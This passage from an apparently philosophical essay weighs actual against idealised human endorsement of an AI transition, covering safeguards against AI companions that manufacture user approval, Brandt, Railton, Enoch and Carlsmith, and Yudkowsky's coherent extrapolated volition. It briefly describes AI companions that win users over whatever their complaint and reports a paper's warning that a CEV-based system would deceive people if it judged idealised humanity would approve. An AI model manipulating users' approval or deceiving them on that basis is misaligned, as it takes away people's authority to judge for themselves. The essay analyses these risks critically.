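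Howard and Williams can both be partly right if the test of an influence is whether it would have worked just as well in a bad cause. A mathematics teacher can convince a class that 7 is a prime number, but would struggle to convince them that 8 is, because the pupils can divide it by two. Her influence depends on her being right. A hypnotist might convince them of both. The companions in policy B resemble the hypnotist, since they win over nearly all dissenters whatever the complaint. Their users' approval is therefore almost no evidence either way.

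### Safeguards that ordinary education could pass

Any safeguard against manufactured approval should still allow people to learn. Education is a useful test of such a safeguard, which should rule out approval produced by state propaganda without disqualifying everyone who has been to school.

One safeguard is to tell people how AI systems have tried to influence them and then ask again whether they endorse the transition. People's approval of a good education generally survives this kind of disclosure. A woman who learns that her primary school teacher set out to make her love reading will probably be grateful, even if the teacher praised some bad stories to encourage her. The disclosure can come years later, since a six-year-old couldn't do much with it. The user with the imaginary ticket, by contrast, would stop approving as soon as they learned what had happened.

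Disclosure will not help everyone, though. The old clown knew exactly what his father had done to his legs and blessed him for it. Someone who believes in a vast conspiracy may treat the disclosure as part of the plot. So although approval that collapses after disclosure was probably worth little, approval that survives may still be the product of manipulation.

People also need sources of information that the AI systems they are judging don't control. Hindsight worked for the shoppers because they had such sources. Schools pass the test when pupils can use a public library, compare teachers and sit exams that an outside board sets and marks. A school that is its pupils' only source of information is much closer to the king's priests, even if everything it teaches is true.

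In the AI transition, having several competing companies would not be enough to ensure independence. If five companies trained their systems to please users, all five systems might tell people what they wanted to hear, so their agreement would prove little. Journalists and statisticians would need to get the facts without going through those systems, which would become harder as they came to rely on AI in their own work.

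A stronger safeguard is to include judges whom the systems can't influence. People who have hardly used AI are the obvious candidates, but they may not understand what they are judging, just as someone who has never learned to read is badly placed to say what reading is worth. Schools usually compromise by using outside examiners, who know the subject but have no stake in the school. People who had lived through the transition in another country, with systems from different developers, might play a similar role.

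Researchers could also measure the influence directly by giving randomly chosen people AI systems that never promote AI. Under policy B, about 60 per cent of this group would endorse the transition, compared with 99 per cent of everyone else. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would easily detect the difference. It would show that the headline figure was far too high, though not which individuals the companions had persuaded. The measured gap would probably be smaller than 39 points because people in the first group would still talk to friends who had companions. The experiment would therefore tend to understate the influence.

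Schools can pass this test too. Because China's textbooks arrived at different times, Cantoni's team could compare students who had used them with students who had not. Such a comparison shows how much of the approval needs a better explanation than the approval itself. It can't settle whether an influence is good, since literacy lessons would also produce a large gap.

The simplest precaution is not to reward developers or their systems for approval. Universities have some experience of rewarding approval. Scott Carrell and James West studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did better in their introductory courses also received better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in later courses that built on the material. Promoting professors on their ratings would therefore have favoured some who taught less of lasting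 value.

An AI company could similarly ask users what they think without training its systems on the answers or tying anyone's pay to them. Systems would still influence people by accident, as teachers do, and the company would still want a good reputation. The people collecting the answers should be independent of the company, and engineers should never receive the results as a score to improve.

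## Would it be better to ask what idealised people would endorse?

Even with good safeguards, the people answering will still be wrong about some things and resigned to others. An alternative is to ask what each of them would say if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. The transition would count as a success if all these idealised people endorsed it, whatever the real people thought.

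### What full information would correct

Philosophers developed this idea mainly to explain what is good for a person. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit him at age four might lose the aversion this way.

In 1986 Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines an improved version, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and never reasons badly. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want, which here is clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus can allow for Lonnie's weaknesses because he is advising Lonnie as Lonnie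 actually is.

David Lewis's 1989 version concerns value in general. Roughly, something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. On this view, someone judging life without paid work would need not only statistics but also the ability to imagine an ordinary day in it.

Full information would correct many of the faults in people's actual judgments. Bob would learn that the conspiracy theory was false. Marta would understand vividly what it is like to have a say in government and what it is like to lack one. The users of the AI companions would find out how the companions had won them over. But full information wouldn't remove attachment, because attachment isn't a factual error. Harman's teenage mother could know everything and still prefer the past in which her son was born.

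### Could one person know enough?

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could hold all this knowledge together. To compare two lives, the idealised person has to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of others. Sobel's example is an Amish life. Someone who has already sampled hundreds of modern lives can't find out what it is like to be an Amish person who has never known them.

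The adviser could instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone who suddenly remembered so many lives could compare them reliably. Rosati added that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A shy man and a gregarious one experience the same party differently, and nobody can be both at once. If the adviser's character is very different from that of the person she advises, it isn't clear why that person should defer to her.

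Sobel also worried that such an adviser might regard an ordinary life much as we regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her real self would be better off dead. A reader's comment on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Arbital's reference page about Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This change may prevent that conclusion, but it doesn't help with lives that depend on ignorance.

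These objections matter less when the question is coarse. Nobody has to experience every possible life to judge that a famine was worse than a good harvest. But the choice between a fast and a slow transition may depend on details that no single person could know.

### Why correct people at all?

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, restates a challenge he first made in 2005. He pointed out in the earlier article that it makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if things are good for people only because people want them, it is unclear why anyone should correct their wants first.

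Enoch's test is whether the reason for idealising fits the reason for consulting people in the first place. Idealising fails this test when we need the actual thing, as a thirsty woman needs actual water. The case for idealising endorsement depends on whether we want people's approval as evidence or as permission. If we ask them to find out how well the transition went, we have good reason to correct their mistakes, as we would correct a watch that was wrong. If we ask them because they are entitled to judge what others did to their lives, replacing their answer with a better-informed one defeats the purpose.

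Defenders of idealising, including Sobel, reply that information just gives people a more accurate view of the things they want. Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how many roles idealising can play.

### Too many idealised selves

Even where idealising is legitimate, somebody has to choose how to do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that different procedures could turn the same person into idealised selves with different values, and that no further fact would make one of them the right one. The order in which she learned things, for example, might affect which values she ended up with. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who had to read it to be fully informed would believe afterwards that it had enlightened her, though beforehand she might have called the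 same process brainwashing.

Facts alone can't settle which idealisation procedure to use, since they don't determine how much weight an intuition should have when it conflicts with a principle. The person's present attitudes might settle it, but they could be mistaken, and she may be just as unsure about how to reflect as about anything else. Asking which procedure her idealised self would choose is circular, and far too many procedures would pass this test. For example, if somebody brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would approve of the brainwashing because it led her to make paperclips.

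Carlsmith still thinks he can be confident that devoting himself to eating bricks would be a mistake, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would do it. Under nearly every idealisation procedure, people would probably also condemn a transition that left most of humanity enslaved. Where the procedures give different results, he thinks people have to decide which of their possible selves to trust, because there is no answer to discover. A company that picked one procedure for everyone would be making that decision for eight billion people.

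### How coherent extrapolated volition works

With coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky tried to turn idealisation into something an AI system could carry out. The system would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The system would leave out his wish to kill Steve. It would also predict how people would influence each other if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody's values develop in isolation.

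The system would keep track of how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now, ranging from wishes he would readily agree with once he heard the explanation to wishes he would find incomprehensible.

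It would then look for places where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly want the same thing and few strongly oppose it. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Where wishes don't cohere, the system should leave matters alone. In Arbital's example, the system would stop AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but it would stay out of the choice of pizza toppings, on which people might never agree.

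Yudkowsky's system would give predicted objections more weight than predicted wishes, so it would need less agreement to forbid something than to bring it about. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make people fill their lives with them. To try to avoid Singularity Regret, the system could treat predicted objections as if people had already made them. It could do this if it predicted that people will one day be as horrified by one of our normal practices as we are by slavery.

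Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point. The system's first task would be to work out what humanity would want to replace it with. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The job would be difficult because even a good future would contain something shocking. He points out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

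### Majorities, spoilers and the proposal's standing now

An extrapolated majority could still treat everyone else badly. Yudkowsky accepts that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he refuses to rule this out in advance because doing so would impose the programmers' own values. Arbital later suggested extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting them reject the result. If they did, the system would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

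A small minority could be dangerous too. One way to combine people's wishes is to let their idealised selves bargain, with the rule that if they can't agree, a random person gets to decide everything. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to this rule. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Ordinary people value a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and hell at −100. Failing to agree is then worth

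0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person, which is worse than nothing. The 1 per cent could therefore demand all of humanity's resources in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and recommends starting with systems that do limited tasks. Several recent papers keep some form of idealising but don't try to work out what all of humanity would want. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects that coherent extrapolated volition can't work until somebody solves the whole extrapolation problem. It also warns that a system built this way would deceive people if it concluded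 that idealised humanity would approve. The paper would instead require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which help with almost any goal, and leave the rest to people with differing values.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) likewise argues against simply copying the preferences people reveal. It argues for starting from rules of rational choice that most people accept, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But such rules aren't enough to settle what someone should prefer. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. To be consistent, this person has to give up one of these preferences, but the rule doesn't determine which.

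*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's rational arguments and find that they share a single extrapolated volition, but a real believer might not be persuaded so easily.

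### Ruth's objection

Suppose that in 2060 everyone endorses the transition except Ruth. Her church teaches that only a being with a soul may pass judgment on a person, and she thinks it was a sin to let AI systems sentence criminals. She understands how the systems work and accepts that they make fewer mistakes than human judges did.

To idealise Ruth, the people running the procedure, or their AI system, must first decide whether her church is right about souls. If it is wrong, a fully informed Ruth would know this and drop her objection, which would make the endorsement unanimous. If it is right, everybody else's idealised self would learn that too, and many of them might join her in objecting. People who assume that the church is wrong will therefore report unanimous endorsement, even though the real Ruth has never changed her mind.

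Yudkowsky thought people of different faiths could agree on the procedure before knowing its result. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who accept extrapolation because they expect humanity to see the truth of Islam, while an atheist accepts it because he expects the opposite. Mongin would call this spurious unanimity. Arbital describes such agreement as an advantage, and compares it to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. But the scientist who turns out to be wrong can inspect the experiment, whereas Ruth can't check a prediction about what she would think if she lost her faith.

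Yudkowsky himself would not let one person treat another this way. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too unreliable at extrapolation and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He thinks AI systems call for different precautions, but people would still choose the procedure and announce the result, so his warning about people applies here too.

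Enoch helps explain what is wrong with overruling Ruth. He compares a Christian Scientist who refuses a blood transfusion because of her religion with a man who refuses one because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks it is worse to override the woman, even if both would accept the transfusion if they were fully rational. Her refusal comes from a commitment central to her life, while the man may see his fear as something to overcome. Enoch adds that this difference would remain even if she were happy with the transfusion afterwards. So neither idealised approval nor later approval would remove the objection to overriding her.

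### When hypothetical consent matters

Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes counts. For example, doctors may give an unconscious patient the blood she needs partly because she would have agreed to it. A critic could object that her consent adds nothing to the justification, because her reasons for agreeing would already justify the transfusion. Enoch replies that the doctors don't need to know those reasons. She might have agreed because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and the transfusion would be permissible in each case.

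This reply works less well for what someone would accept if she were rational. To find that out, we may have to ask which reasons are good, and those reasons then provide the justification. The same is true of the claim that fully rational people would endorse the AI transition. Appealing to these imaginary people adds nothing unless the claim means more than that there are good reasons for the transition.

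Enoch distinguishes two things that actual consent can protect, non-alienation (living by one's own deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the final say). If his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but she overrides a decision that is his to make. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation, but it can't protect sovereignty, because what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant once he has asked for the salt.

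Enoch thinks sovereignty matters enormously in politics. A dictator whose policies matched everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. So a company that imposed AI on the world could not defend itself by showing that the change suited what people cared about most, even if it had correctly predicted that it would.

### Actual and idealised endorsement compared

| | Actual endorsement | Idealised endorsement |
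|---|---|---|
| Can anyone observe it? | Yes, by asking people | No, someone has to predict it |
| Can anyone manipulate it? | Yes, by changing what people believe or want | Yes, by choosing the procedure or its starting point |
| Does it respect the person's authority? | It counts her own answer, though too late to stop the change | It may respect her commitments, but not her right to decide |
| Does it yield agreement? | Almost never completely | Perhaps more often, but nobody knows how much |

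If a company predicts in 2026 that people will later endorse the transition, a survey in 2060 can prove the prediction wrong. Nobody can test in this way a prediction about what idealised people would endorse, because there will never be any idealised people to survey.

Idealising also moves the opportunity for manipulation without removing it. A procedure that started from people as they were in 2060 would include whatever the AI systems had done to them by then, and giving them more information might not undo it. Starting from people as they were in 2026 would avoid this, but would ignore anything they had sensibly learned since.

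A developer could also keep trying procedures until one gave the desired result. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts at designing the procedure and would be very reluctant to go through sixteen. If each procedure had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that everyone would endorse a bad transition, the chance of at least one such error would be 27 per cent with three procedures and 81 per cent with sixteen.

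It is unclear whether idealising people would make them agree more. Yudkowsky expects it to remove disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, and he suggests that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. But if Carlsmith is right that one person could have several idealised selves who disagree with each other, we have little reason to expect eight billion people to agree unanimously.

### Informing people and asking again

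A position between the two relies on people's actual judgments, provided they are informed and reasonable. Somebody opens the boxes and asks Fred again, instead of predicting what he would say if he knew where the diamond was. This corrects only mistakes that people recognise once they see the evidence. *Positive Alignment* similarly distinguishes AI guidance that users authorise to help them live up to their own goals from goals that somebody else defines or enforces for them.

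Ruth is already informed. Whether her objection is reasonable in Scanlon's sense depends on what she wants changed. Abolishing AI courts would send more innocent people to prison, so others could reasonably refuse. But letting her and the rest of her church choose a human judge for their own trials might burden everyone else very little, and refusing them would be hard to justify. An idealised Ruth who had lost her faith would not have asked for that choice.

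A government could abuse the requirement by dismissing all its critics as uninformed. Enoch acknowledges a related danger in letting the state decide which of its citizens' commitments are deep. Applying the same standard to people who approve would help, as would the safeguards against influence already described. When someone's answer rests on a mistake, researchers should explain the mistake and ask again, and they should keep the answer even if it doesn't change. Some people will remain misinformed, so this approach would rarely produce unanimity.

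Predictions are still useful for people who can't answer, such as a man the transition killed before anyone could ask him. He made no decision that anyone could override, but those who knew him may be able to say whether the transition went against what he cared about most. They should be cautious, because people don't always act on their deepest commitments. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have given in and asked for a blood transfusion, but Enoch isn't sure what the doctors should do. Researchers should therefore report such predictions separately from the answers of people who can speak for themselves.
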